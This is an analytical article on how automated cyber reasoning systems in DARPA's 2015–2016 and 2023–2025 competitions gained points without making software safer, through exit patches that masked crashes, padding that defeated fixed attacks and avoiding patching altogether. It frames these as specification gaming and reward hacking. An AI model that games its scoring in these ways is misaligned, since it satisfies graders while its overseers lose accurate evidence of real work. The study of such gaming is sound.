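# Scoring exploits and patch behaviour in autonomous cyber competitions as evidence of specification gaming

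## The competitions and the meaning of specification gaming

The Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) were prize competitions for computer programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised both, the second jointly with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. The entrants were usually called cyber reasoning systems (CRSs). Teams built each CRS over months or years but could not intervene once an event began, and a scoring algorithm turned the system's output into points.

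The organisers wrote the scoring rules to reward systems that made software safer. But some systems gained points without making the software any safer, and others lost points for real repairs. AI safety researchers call one version of this problem specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while missing what its designers wanted. The competitions are a good place to look for it because much of the evidence is public. For instance, the *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, which Lunge Technology curates, contains the programs from the 2015 and 2016 events, along with the patches, attacks and scores.

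### One service under attack

The 2016 final was an attack-defence competition, in which each side runs the same vulnerable services, keeps its own working and attacks the others'. Human hackers have played such games, called "capture the flag", for decades.

One service might be a small mail server that copies each incoming message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that the message fits. A message that is too long overwrites adjacent memory, and a skilled attacker can use this to crash the server, take it over or read its secrets. Every team runs an identical copy, so every team starts with the same vulnerability.

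A rival that finds the mistake can write a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input or program that demonstrates a flaw by triggering it. The rival scores by launching the PoV at the other teams' copies. The owner wants to fix the flaw before that happens, but users still need their mail. In the contest, a referee stands in for these users by sending up to 1,050 test requests to each service in every round and checking the replies. The referee mixes the rivals' attacks in with the tests, so a defender has to tell them apart by their content.

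There are broadly two ways to defend the server. A targeted patch corrects the one mistake, here by adding the missing length check. A generic defence hardens the whole program without identifying the flaw, for example by guarding every access to memory. The security company Trail of Bits built both kinds into the CRS it entered in the 2015 qualifier. Its *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that targeted patches ran slightly faster, while generic ones also stopped flaws that the company's CRS had never found. Either kind can disrupt normal service, since a length check set too low rejects legitimate long messages and thousands of added guards slow the server down.

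Players in human contests usually have an account on the server and can stop processes or swap files by hand. LegitBS (2016), the group behind the human contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, explained that the Cyber Grand Challenge format removed this access. A CRS could influence the score only through the files it submitted. It uploaded its patched program, called a replacement binary, and its PoVs to the scoring system, which ran them. It could also submit filters for network traffic.

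### Why a security score is not enough

If the referee counted only successful attacks, the best defence of the mail server would be to switch it off or replace it with a program that accepts connections and ignores them. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' account of how they designed the scoring, starts from the observation that a program which does nothing has perfect security. DARPA's brochure for spectators at the final, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, makes the same point for a lay audience.

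So the organisers also measured availability, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a patched service still works and how little it has slowed or grown. They multiplied the other scores by it, so a server that didn't work scored zero, however secure it was. But availability can also be gamed by leaving the flawed program untouched, which keeps it working perfectly but open to attack. Each measure therefore has to limit gaming of the other, and how well this works depends on the attacks that the patched program actually faces. If nobody attacks a flawed server, it gets the same security score as a repaired one.

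### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA (2013) announced the Cyber Grand Challenge in October 2013 as the first tournament for fully automatic network defence. It considered finding and fixing flaws by hand too slow, because skilled analysts could spend weeks or months on a single problem while attackers exploited the delay. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) gives the aim as "a new generation of autonomous cyber defense capabilities" that would work at machine speed and reason better than human experts. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, was more modest shortly before the final. In DARPA's *Top Teams' Automated Cybersecurity Systems Preparing for Final Face-off* (2016), he acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether machines could do this kind of reasoning at all, and said that a clear proof of concept would be revolutionary.

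DARPA (2015) reported that 28 of the 104 registered teams reached the qualifier, which took place on 3 June 2015. Each CRS had 24 hours to work through 131 programs that specialists had written for the event, each with at least one deliberate memory flaw. Each system returned a replacement binary for as many programs as it could and, where possible, an input that crashed the original. At this stage the organisers, not the rival systems, attacked the replacements, using the specialists' reference PoVs and the PoVs that competitors had submitted. Seven teams qualified.

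The final, on 4 August 2016 in Las Vegas, was the full attack-defence game. It ran for 96 rounds over just over nine hours and used 82 challenge sets. Each challenge set was one vulnerable service, made of one or more programs and scored separately. The organisers introduced and retired services on a schedule, with about fifteen in play at a time. A PoV now had to crash the service in a precisely controlled way, which stood in for taking it over, or reveal four bytes from a protected page of memory, which stood in for stealing a secret. A simple crash no longer counted as proof. DARPA awarded the first prize of $2 million to Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure (DARPA, 2016). Xandra, from the team TECHx, came second, and Shellphish's Mechanical Phish came third.

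Price and colleagues wrote that the organisers hoped to turn entrants' efforts towards automated defence, "not analysis and defeat of the scoring algorithm". The rules let DARPA disqualify anyone whose actions violated the "spirit of the competition", which required human judgment. But the scoring itself had to be automatic, because the machines would submit far more than people could mark by hand. No judge assessed whether a patch was a sensible repair, so the score could reflect the organisers' aims only through automatic measurements.

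### The AI Cyber Challenge

Seven years later, DARPA (2023) launched a more practical successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, to produce tools for defending the software that power grids, hospitals and financial systems depend on. Much of that software is open source, so anyone may read and reuse the code, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to make their technology available to the entrants, who could build their systems around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The teams of 2016 had no such models.

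Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the competition in detail using its records, the finalists' code and conversations with organisers and teams. They report that 42 teams entered and seven advanced from the semifinal at DEF CON in August 2024. In the final, each CRS had around 143 hours, $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The final used 53 challenge projects, 48 of which counted for points, drawn from real C and Java programs. One was Wireshark, a network analysis tool with nearly five million lines of code. Most of the flaws were artificial and modelled on historical ones, but a system could also score by finding a genuine flaw that nobody had planted.

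The contest no longer used the attack-defence format. Systems worked from source code, whereas their predecessors had only compiled programs, and they sent their findings to the organisers instead of attacking one another. A rival's work could still hurt a team's results, because the organisers tested each patch against PoVs from every team. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced that August that Team Atlanta had won, ahead of Trail of Bits and Theori, and that the seven systems together had found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43.

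The purpose had changed as much as the format. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on the winning system by members of Team Atlanta, describes the earlier contest as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture and contrasts it with the new demand for practical impact. Finalists had to release their systems as open source. DARPA (2025) wanted tools that government and industry could use immediately, and gave patching three times the weight of finding a flaw. This raised the standard for a good patch. In 2016 a repair that held up in the competition was evidence that the idea could work, but by 2025 a repair that passed every test did not serve the competition's purpose if no maintainer would accept it.

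### What specification gaming means

The term is used in research on how AI systems pursue the goals people set them. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, experimenters wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The program controlling the arm learned by trial and error, and they rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The program learned to flip the red block over, which was easier than picking it up and placing it on the blue one. Flipping the block raised its bottom face, so the program collected the reward without stacking anything.

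Krakovna and colleagues blamed the specification rather than the learning program, which had done what it was rewarded for. They also warned that better programs make the problem worse because they may find loopholes that weaker ones would miss. A mail server that doesn't respond to its users, in a contest that counts only break-ins, has the same structure as the flipped block.

Whether a strategy counts as specification gaming depends on what the designers intended, which is harder to establish than a score. Krakovna and colleagues knew of no objective way to tell whether an unexpected solution is a brilliant success or a useless trick. DARPA's published aims are the nearest thing to a record of the designers' intention, but they are broad and do not settle every case.

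*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed score from a poorly secured environment, though it concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. A contest that awarded points only for security would have a flawed score, and the organisers would have to change the scoring rule. If a bug in the contest network let one team rewrite another's results, the rule might be sound and the organisers would need to fix the network. The paper uses "reward hacking" as another name for specification gaming, whereas *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves it for what a model learns to exploit during training. It studies specification gaming in finished models as they carry out tasks. That second usage suits the competitions better, because they scored what finished systems did. CAISI, a US government institute that tests AI models, uses a still narrower term, "grader gaming",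 for exploiting a gap in an automatic scoring system to do well without fulfilling the spirit of the task.

### Builder, system and accident

The program in the Lego experiment found its trick by trial and error, so the trick's origin is fairly clear. The origin is less clear with a CRS, because engineers who had read the rules programmed most of what it did. A gain in points without a gain in security could come from the engineers, from the machine's behaviour during the event, or from luck.

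The ban on human help applied only while an event was running, so engineers could legitimately decide anything beforehand, including how to play for points. Trail of Bits, for example, tried both kinds of patching before the qualifier and chose generic defence throughout, and its CRS carried out that choice. Engineers can also make such decisions specifically to improve the score. People on one team in the 2016 final had the clever idea of putting a decoy flaw, harmless in the arena, into most of the team's replacement binaries. The decoy repaired nothing, but several opponents wasted attacks on it.

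Other choices were made by the system at run time. Another finalist's CRS monitored the availability scores of its patched services, and when one scored badly it restored the original program, including the known flaw. That could recover availability points, but it gave up the patch's protection. The builders had written this rule, and the system decided only when and where to apply it. Language models can leave more decisions to the system. Zhang and colleagues describe Theori's RoboDuck, third in 2025, as a design that gives the models as much autonomy as possible, whereas Trail of Bits' Buttercup, which came second, confined them to narrow steps in a fixed procedure. The more a system works out for itself during the event, the more its behaviour is evidence about the system rather than its builders.

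Some results were at least partly accidental. When one CRS in the 2016 final had no working attack, it submitted random guesses at the secret bytes. One guess was right, and the team scored for a theft without having found a way in. The analyst fuzyll (2016) noted in *the only winning move* that Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly, and it still finished first.

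A deliberate policy and a bug can be hard to tell apart from the outside. One finalist's CRS patched a service after a successful attack and then left it alone, even when the patch had driven availability to zero. Price and colleagues attributed this to a bug, having learned from an interview that the team had made a last-minute decision to remove the code for responding to poor availability. Without the interview, the behaviour could have been read as a policy of avoiding the penalty for a second replacement.

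## The 2015 qualifier: patches that exited instead of crashing

Each self-funded team that reached the final through the June 2015 qualifier won $750,000. DARPA told entrants it would score their systems on how well they found and mitigated flaws with little damage to each program's function. To test whether a patch had dealt with a flaw, the organisers sent the patched program an attack and checked whether it crashed. A program that shuts itself down also avoids crashing, and at least one team based its patching strategy on this.

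### How the formula worked

A CRS scored points on each program separately, and its total was the sum over all the programs except five that DARPA used only as diagnostics. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), a running list of answers to competitors, gives the score for one program as a product of three numbers:

score = availability × security × attack

Availability was at most 1. The attack term, which the rules call "evaluation", was 2 if the CRS also submitted a PoV that crashed the original program, and 1 if it didn't.

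Security combined two measurements. The reference score was the fraction of the organisers' reference PoVs that failed to crash the patched program. The consensus score was 1 if no competitor's PoV crashed it, and 0 if any did. A patch that stopped none of the reference PoVs got a security score of 0. For any other patch, the organisers calculated:

security = 1 + ½ × (reference score + consensus score)

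Suppose the mail server came with four reference PoVs. A patch that stopped one of them but was defeated by a rival's PoV would have a security score of 1 + ½ × (¼ + 0) = 1.125. A patch that stopped every attack would score 2. Stopping a single reference PoV was therefore the most valuable thing a patch could do, since it earned more than half the maximum.

Price and colleagues checked the formula's incentives against four simple strategies. The table shows their results, which assume that patches work perfectly and don't reduce availability. The last column uses an earlier draft of the formula, which DARPA opened to public comment in December 2013.

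| Strategy | Availability | Security | Attack | Score | Score under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (patch and attack) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Defence only | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 |

The draft had no rule that set security to zero. A system that returned the original program untouched would have had a security score of 1, or 1.5 if no competitor found the flaw. A system that attacked without patching would have scored 2, as much as a perfect defender. In the final version, which DARPA released in March 2014, both strategies earned nothing, so the do-nothing baseline, the score of an entrant that connects but neither patches nor attacks, was zero. The organisers wanted to reward attacks without making them compulsory, so a purely defensive system could still do reasonably well.

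### Guarding against fake teams

The requirement to stop a reference PoV also protected the qualifier against cheating. The event was online and open to many teams, and the organisers worried that one competitor might secretly register extra teams, which they called "sock puppets". The rules required teams to be wholly separate, but the organisers also wanted a scoring formula that would give competitors little benefit from breaking this rule. They red-teamed the formula by looking for ways to beat it, and about four weeks before the event DARPA published some of the attacks it had considered.

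In one of these, each fake team would submit working PoVs that contained the same secret marker, perhaps an odd word in the subject line of an overlong message to the mail server. The real team's patch would reject any message containing that word and leave the flaw unfixed. If the security score had risen with the number of PoVs a patch blocked, the real team could have improved its score by registering more fake teams.

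The final formula prevented this in two ways. Extra PoVs could lower the consensus score but never raise it, so a patch that blocked a hundred of them earned no more than one that faced none. A patch also got no credit until it stopped a reference PoV, which came from the program's author and didn't contain the marker. Fake teams could still submit genuine PoVs to lower their rivals' consensus scores, but this took at most half a point off a rival's security score, and honest teams could do the same.

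Similar worries shaped other parts of the formula. DARPA accepted only one PoV per program from each team, because a system could otherwise have submitted thousands of versions of the same attack. It gave no extra credit for PoVs that worked on rivals' patches, because fake teams could have planted flaws in their own patches for the real team to exploit. When a competitor asked why DARPA couldn't add the systems' own PoVs to the reference set, DARPA replied that fake teams could then have filled the set with attacks that the real team already blocked.

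Because of that last decision, a system would score zero under the formula if it repaired only a flaw that no reference PoV triggered, even though the repair was a real improvement. Some programs in the first practice event, in December 2014, contained such flaws. DARPA said that it had refined its procedures, and no such flaws counted in the ranking of the second practice event. In the first event, the scoring system also wrongly recorded one reference PoV as unable to crash its target, which inflated the scores of several patches until a team called FuzzBomb reported the problem.

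### A clean exit in place of a crash

The organisers had thought hard about who might supply the attacks but less about how the contest would judge whether an attack had worked, and the gap appeared in the judging.

DARPA declined to define a software flaw. It told competitors that an input proved a flaw if the contest's instruments could detect its effect. In the qualifier, only a crash of the kind caused by memory errors counted. Shellphish (2016) summed up the rule as "crash == exploit" when presenting its system at DEF CON.

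The presentation also explained why some easy ways to avoid a crash didn't work. A program that exits immediately fails the functional tests. On an ordinary operating system, one line of code can make a program exit quietly when it would otherwise crash, but the contest's operating system had no such feature. Monitoring the program's behaviour throughout would have slowed it down too much.

Team Shellphish (2017) analysed other teams' patches from the qualifier in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* and found that at least one qualifying team's system replaced the crashing instruction with a command to exit whenever it discovered a crash. The patched program then exited under attack instead of crashing, so the organisers' test treated the attack as a failure and the team earned defence points. Team Shellphish described the resulting score as non-negligible, but did not name the team or say how many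 of its patches worked this way.

The availability score was supposed to catch patches that damaged a program. But the organisers sent attacks and functional tests over separate connections, each with a fresh copy of the program, so an exit triggered by an attack never interrupted a test. The patch lost availability only if a legitimate test reached the replaced instruction. If that instruction handled every message, the mail server would disconnect every client and score close to zero. If it belonged to a command that few tests used, the patch might lose very little, even though nobody could use the command any more.

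A system using this method could also benefit from the attack term by submitting the crash it had found as a PoV, which would double its score. If availability was 0.9 and the patch stopped every attack, the system would earn 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 3.6 out of a possible 4 points for the program. The zero rule made such a patch even more attractive, because a system that found a flaw but couldn't repair it properly would otherwise get nothing for the program.

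### CGrex and Fidget

Team Shellphish's own system also avoided crashes without always removing the flaw, though more selectively. The team used two tools to generate patches, and the system chose between the results using basic tests for crashes and speed.

CGrex, the targeted tool, took the PoVs the team's system had found and identified the instruction at which each one crashed the program. It then added a check immediately before that instruction, which made the program exit if it was about to use memory unavailable to it and continue otherwise. CGrex repeated the process until none of the known PoVs caused a crash. This could earn the same security score as an unconditional exit while reducing availability less, because legitimate requests could still execute the instruction.

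Fidget was a generic defence that Shellphish had developed for human contests before DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge. It added unused space around temporary data in the program's memory, sometimes thousands of bytes at a time. If the mail server had this extra space, a message that was a hundred bytes too long would spill harmlessly into it, but a much longer message could still overwrite something important. Fidget earned security points because the existing attacks no longer caused a crash, even though the length check was still missing.

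Fidget also had problems with availability. It is hard to tell from a compiled program where one piece of data ends and another begins, and the tool sometimes separated data that belonged together. Team Shellphish called some of the results "hilariously broken" and reduced the risk by adding a safer mode that inserted space in fewer places.

Changing the layout worked so well because the attacks were fixed. The programs' authors had written the reference PoVs for the original versions, and competitors' systems had developed theirs without seeing one another's patches. The organisers ran the same attacks against every patch. A real attacker whose message failed to crash the mail server could try a longer one, but no attacker in the qualifier could adjust in this way. Team Shellphish concluded that "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system is arranged,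 was extremely effective there. Trusting only reference PoVs had stopped fake teams from controlling the most important attacks, but it also meant that those attacks could not adapt to a patch.

The qualifier's main result, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*, was that the teams together fixed all 590 flaws the developers knew about. A flaw counted as fixed if a known attack no longer crashed the program, so the total could include flaws that a system had only covered with an exit or moved out of an attack's reach. The result shows that for every known flaw, some system produced a patch that passed the test, but it doesn't show that every flaw was repaired.

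### How much protection an exit gives

A clean exit can still be a defence. If a program stops in time after an attacker has corrupted its memory, the attacker can't take it over or read its secrets, and for many services a lost connection is much better than a stolen password. Trail of Bits relied on the same idea, ending programs that were about to make an invalid memory access.

DARPA had also not ruled out this approach. When a competitor asked whether a system had to isolate and remove flaws or could submit any secure replacement, DARPA answered that it set no specific requirements for how systems made their patches. Price and colleagues similarly explained that they didn't prescribe a method out of fairness to teams with different techniques. They also wrote that they wanted to encourage systems to correct flaws rather than mask them, but either kind of patch could pass the qualifier's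 crash test.

How much an exit protects depends on when it happens. An overlong message damages memory first, and the program may crash only later, when it tries to use the damaged data. Exiting at the point of the crash does not prevent the earlier damage, which a different attack might exploit without reaching the exit. CGrex had a similar weakness because it checked for memory that the program could not use. An attacker who directed the program to usable memory would not have triggered the check.

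A patch that exits also lets an attacker shut the program down. In the qualifier this ended only the attacker's own connection, but a crash would have done no more harm. On a server that handles all its users in a single process, one bad message could disconnect everyone, and the attacker could keep sending it. DARPA had told competitors that the qualifier would let them mitigate flaws that only allowed an attacker to deny service. A patch that exited could earn full security points for such a flaw while leaving users just as exposed to interruption.

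The crash test could also be unfair to defences that worked. DARPA warned competitors that stopping attackers from running code would not necessarily improve their security scores. If a defence stopped a takeover by crashing the program, the attack still counted as successful. Team Shellphish used this kind of protection in the 2016 final, where an ordinary crash no longer proved a vulnerability. To earn credit in 2015, the same protection would have needed to make the program exit instead, which would have changed the score without making the program safer.

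DARPA imposed no rule against exit patches in 2015. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge later dealt with unrealistic patches more directly.

### Why Trail of Bits finished ninth

Trail of Bits' results show that making programs exit safely was not enough to do well. Its system found flaws in 65 programs, the second-highest number of any team, and successfully patched 94, so at least 29 of the patched programs were ones in which it had found no flaw. It ranked fourth for security but finished ninth overall, missing the final by two places.

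Of the 94 programs it patched, 56 kept all of their functions, 30 kept some and 8 didn't work at all. But the company mainly blamed speed, on which it came last among the top ten teams. Its system translated each program into another form, added checks to every memory access that it couldn't show to be safe, and translated the program back. The patched programs ran slowly even when nobody was attacking them. Replacing one crashing instruction with an exit barely slows a program. A patch that disabled a little-used part of a program could therefore score higher than one that protected the whole program but slowed it down.

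The company had also tuned its patches to the wrong measurements. DARPA kept the official measuring tools secret so that competitors couldn't game them, and Trail of Bits had to build its own. These suggested that memory use was the main problem, so the team reduced it at the expense of processing time. The official results were almost the reverse:

| | Median extra processing time | Median extra memory |
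|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits's own measurement of its worst method | 33% | 69% |
| Official measurement in the qualifier | 76% | 28% |

By its own calculation the system had scored 106 points, enough for second place. Its official score was 21.36.

The secrecy was only partial. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* showed competitors how to estimate their patches' performance, but warned that the official measurements were more precise. Teams could also have their patches scored at the two practice events. Trail of Bits accepted some of the blame because its patching wasn't fully working until after the second event. Price and colleagues later acknowledged that withholding the details had created too much ambiguity and led some teams to model the measurements incorrectly. The secrecy did not prevent exit patches, because the rule that only a crash counted was public, but Trail of Bits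 said it would have fixed the slowness if it had known how bad it was.

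## The 2016 final: why not patching often scored better

A system that returned every program unchanged would have scored zero in the qualifier. In the final, fourteen months later, a system that did nothing would have come third by two separate estimates, a place worth $750,000. The organisers had kept the structure of the scoring formula but changed what counted as secure and penalised patching, so a sound patch could easily lose more points than it saved.

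### The new formula

Each service earned its own score in every round it was in play:

score = 100 × availability × security × attack

Availability still ran from 0 to 1. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service in that round and 1 if any rival did. The attack term was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals whose copy of the service the system broke into, so a PoV that worked against two of them gave 1.33. A service could earn at most 400 points in a round. If a system left a service alone, it earned 200 points, or 100 if a rival broke in.

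The organisers no longer used reference PoVs, so only a rival's PoV could lower a security score. Price and colleagues expected the systems to keep changing their programs in response to attacks, and thought PoVs written for the original programs were unlikely to work after the first round.

The organisers also penalised patching. When a CRS replaced a program, that service scored zero for one round, while rivals could download the new version and look for weaknesses in it. Changing a network filter carried the same penalty. The organisers wanted to imitate the real consequences of taking a service offline and to stop systems from relying on constant replacement as a defence. The penalty was also one of the precautions against gaming that they adopted after red-teaming the formula.

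Price and colleagues illustrated the new formula with a game between an active system and an idle one. If the active system defended perfectly but never attacked, it scored 200 per service, the same as its idle opponent. If it attacked successfully, it scored 400 and held the opponent to 100, whether or not it had patched. Their example left out the round of downtime, which would have put the pure defender behind the idle system.

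### When a patch paid for itself

Suppose a CRS launches no attacks and perfectly patches the mail server before anyone has attacked it. The CRS loses the 200 points that the server would have earned in the round it was down. It then saves 100 points in each later round in which an attack would have succeeded, so the patch raises its score only if it stops attacks in more than two rounds. If the CRS also has successful attacks of its own, both amounts grow by the same factor and the threshold stays the same. With an attack term of 2, for example, it loses 400 points and saves 200 in each of those later rounds.

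A CRS can't know in advance which services its rivals will break. If they break a fraction *p* of all services, and a patch saves *n* rounds on each of those, then patching everything early pays only if:

100 × *p* × *n* > 200, or *n* > 2/*p*

Shellphish expected rivals to break about 70% of services. At that rate, a patch on an attacked service had to save about three rounds to break even. The systems broke only 20 of the 82 challenge sets, or 24%, so a patch had to save just over eight rounds.

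In DARPA's round-by-round scores, a challenge set stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average, and attacks succeeded in about 13 rounds against each of the 20 sets that were broken. Perfect patches would therefore have cleared the threshold, but waiting for an attack before patching was better than patching early. The table gives the points for a service in play for 17 rounds, with any attacks starting in round 5 and succeeding every round from then on. The system that waits submits its patch in round 6, is down in round 7 and is safe from round 8.

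| Policy | Points if rivals attack | Points if they don't | Average at 70% attacked | Average at 24% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never patch | 2,100 | 3,400 | 2,490 | 3,083 |
| Patch early | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Patch after the first attack | 3,000 | 3,400 | 3,120 | 3,302 |

Early patching is the best of the three policies if rivals break more than half of all services, but at the actual rate, waiting is better. Price and colleagues also concluded from the results that patching in advance might suit a contest with many successful attacks, but that in this one a system would have scored more by patching only in response to an attack.

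The table also assumes that a patch does no damage, and the result is very sensitive to this assumption. At the actual rate of attack, early patching loses its advantage over never patching once the patches reduce availability by a little under 4% on average. A patch that reduces availability by more than half is worse than being successfully attacked in every round. David Brumley, chief executive of ForAllSecure, the company behind Mayhem, wrote in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that when a patch added more than 5% overhead, it might have been better to run the original buggy program.

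Even the best patch could only lose points on the 62 challenge sets that nobody broke. Each set still contained the flaw that its author had planted, so a patch that removed the flaw made the program safer.

### How the systems timed their patches

Team Shellphish considered four patching policies for Mechanical Phish before the final: never patch, always patch, patch when a rival broke a service, or patch just after launching its own attack. The reason for the last policy was that a rival might copy the attack from the network traffic and use it against Mechanical Phish's own unpatched copy of the service.

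The team thought patching when exploited was the best policy in principle but very hard to carry out. The contest told each system when its programs crashed, but a crash didn't necessarily mean an attack had scored. Replaying the incoming traffic to find out was also difficult, because the programs behaved in complicated ways.

So the team chose to patch everything, based on what it later called "fast-and-loose calculations". Its 70% estimate came from the share of programs that systems had crashed in the qualifier, and matched the share of practice programs that Shellphish could exploit at the time. But a crash alone no longer counted in the final, and turning a crash into a working attack proved much harder than finding the crash. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 working attacks, partly because of bugs in its own code.

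Mechanical Phish normally patched a service in its second round of play, or one round later if it had an attack ready to try first. It submitted patches 107 times, because it withdrew some bad patches and a timing bug made it submit others more than once. Team Shellphish estimated that it lost around 17,000 points to downtime alone.

Mayhem was far more selective and patched only ten programs. Team leader Alex Rebert told Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that Mayhem looked for signs that an attack was likely. One sign was finding a flaw within seconds, which suggested that rivals would find it too. Mayhem also tried to use the scoring penalty for patching against its rivals. When it could crash a program but not take it over, it sent them the crash anyway to try to get them to patch needlessly.

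Price and colleagues described three other approaches without naming the teams:

- Team A generally replaced a program only after a rival had broken it, and never replaced it again. This was close to the best policy, except that the missing code for handling poor availability left some services scoring zero.
- Team B replaced all but three of its services, apparently regardless of attacks, and went back to the original program if availability was poor. The description closely fits Mechanical Phish.
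- Team C replaced half of its services, also regardless of attacks. If availability was poor, it usually uploaded another patch.

Restoring the original caused a second round of downtime, so Team B could lose 400 points and end up with the flaw it had started with. Team C lost the same number by installing a second patch, but had a chance of keeping the protection. Team A's mistake lost the most points because it left the service with zero availability, so replacing it again would not have lowered the score further.

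Price and colleagues judged all three strategies suboptimal and noted that several teams had lost points by pre-emptively patching services that nobody ever broke. In interviews after the event, some teams said that the penalty had led them to delay patches or avoid replacing a program twice. The organisers had wanted this restraint, but it applied to first repairs as much as to constant swapping.

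### The final standings

DARPA confirmed Mayhem's and Xandra's places the morning after the final. It awarded third place to Mechanical Phish on 7 August, after further verification. The table lists the official scores beside Team Shellphish's count of attacks. A flag is one successful attack on one rival. The last column shows how often rivals broke a system's own services, counting each service at most once per round.

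| System (team) | Score | Flags captured | Service-rounds broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 187 | 160 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 214 | 61 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 402 | 68 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 265 | 87 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 392 | 104 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 22 | 189 |
| Crspy (disekt) | 236,248 | 210 | 127 |

The ranking doesn't follow either measure of security. Mayhem won with the second-worst defensive record and fewer flags than five of its rivals. Jima had the worst record on both measures but beat Crspy by more than 10,000 points. Since Crspy did better on both attack and defence, availability, including downtime, is the only part of the formula that can explain the difference. Mechanical Phish captured the most flags and lost them on the fewest challenge sets, 12, yet finished more than 15,000 points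 behind the winner.

Xandra is the main example of a system that defended well and was rewarded for it. Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues report in *Xandra* that the system came first in security and second in availability. Team Shellphish guessed that Xandra could detect when a rival was exploiting it and patched only then.

### Replaying the final with fewer patches

After the event, Team Shellphish used the released data to work out how Mechanical Phish would have scored under other policies. The team assumed that once any system had broken a service, the same attack would have worked on an unpatched Mechanical Phish in that round and every later round.

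| Policy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (actual result) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Attack, then patch | 271,506 | 1st |

Never patching would have added 12,613 points to the team's score and put it in second place, which paid $1 million, $250,000 more than the team won. Patching after attacking would have beaten Mayhem by 1,464 points and won $2 million. The team based this last calculation on the availability scores its patches had actually received, so the improvement came from timing and from making fewer patches, not from better patches.

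An independent analyst working from the same data put the do-nothing baseline higher, at 258,500. The estimates differ mainly because the analyst deducted points for a service only in rounds when an attack on it succeeded against at least one real system, whereas Team Shellphish kept deducting them until the service left the game. The analyst also assumed perfect availability. Team Shellphish can't have done so, because every score would then have been a multiple of 100.

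Both estimates could be too high because they count only attacks that worked on a real opponent. If every rival had already patched a flaw, a system might have held back its attack or tried it without success, but the attack could still have worked on an idle system. Team Shellphish thought this was probably rare, because Mayhem had patched so little that there was nearly always an unpatched target. The analyst suggested running every submitted PoV against the original programs to settle the matter, but had not done this.

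The estimates also compare a hypothetical idle system with its rivals' real scores. Such a system would have been an easy target, which could have raised the rivals' attack terms. Its lead over Mechanical Phish, the most prolific attacker, was only 1,226 points on one estimate and 4,048 on the other, so it might not have finished third. Both estimates still put it well above the bottom four teams.

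### A strategy from game theory

Team Shellphish found its best policy with hindsight. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a system could have found a good policy during the event. Brumley and members of Shellphish worked on the paper.

In their model, two players look for the same flaw, and neither knows whether the other has found it. A player who knows about the flaw can attack, patch, or keep it for later. Attacking may reveal the flaw, because the victim may copy the attack and send it back. Patching also reveals it, because the opponent can study the patch to see what it fixed. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own.

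To apply this to the final, Bao and colleagues treated each service as a separate game between Mechanical Phish and the six other systems combined, and used the contest's scoring rule for the payoffs. In the original model one player's gain is always the other's loss, but this isn't true of the contest, so they simplified the calculation and looked only one round ahead.

In their first test, they estimated the systems' abilities from the first 80 rounds and applied the strategy to the rest. Mechanical Phish's score for those last rounds rose from 38,598.7 to 40,733.3, more than any real team earned on the same 11 programs. The strategy did better on five of the programs and equally well on the other six. In the second test, they used only the first 15 rounds for their estimates and calculated a whole-game score of 268,543, which would have put Mechanical Phish second.

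The strategy still included patching, initially on the assumption that patches would not lower availability scores. After one round, a patch's real availability score was known, so the points lost by keeping it could be compared with the expected loss from attacks. The strategy then withdrew some of the patches. Its total is only 1,478 points above Team Shellphish's figure for never patching, although the two calculations rest on different assumptions. The result shows that a system could have learned a better policy from information available early in the game. It doesn't show what would happen if every system played this way, because Bao and colleagues kept the other teams' actions fixed.

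### How Mayhem won after it stalled

Mayhem came close to running the do-nothing experiment for real. DARPA numbered the 96 rounds from 0 to 95, and the scores fall into three periods:

| Rounds | Mayhem | Doing nothing (independent estimate) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 87,201 | 75,500 | +11,701 |
| 30–70 | 116,241 | 116,300 | −59 |
| 71–95 | 66,600 | 66,700 | −100 |
| Total | 270,042 | 258,500 | +11,542 |

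Mayhem had earned its whole margin over an idle system by the end of round 29. In the remaining 66 rounds it scored very slightly less than an idle system would have, but it still won by 8,006 points.

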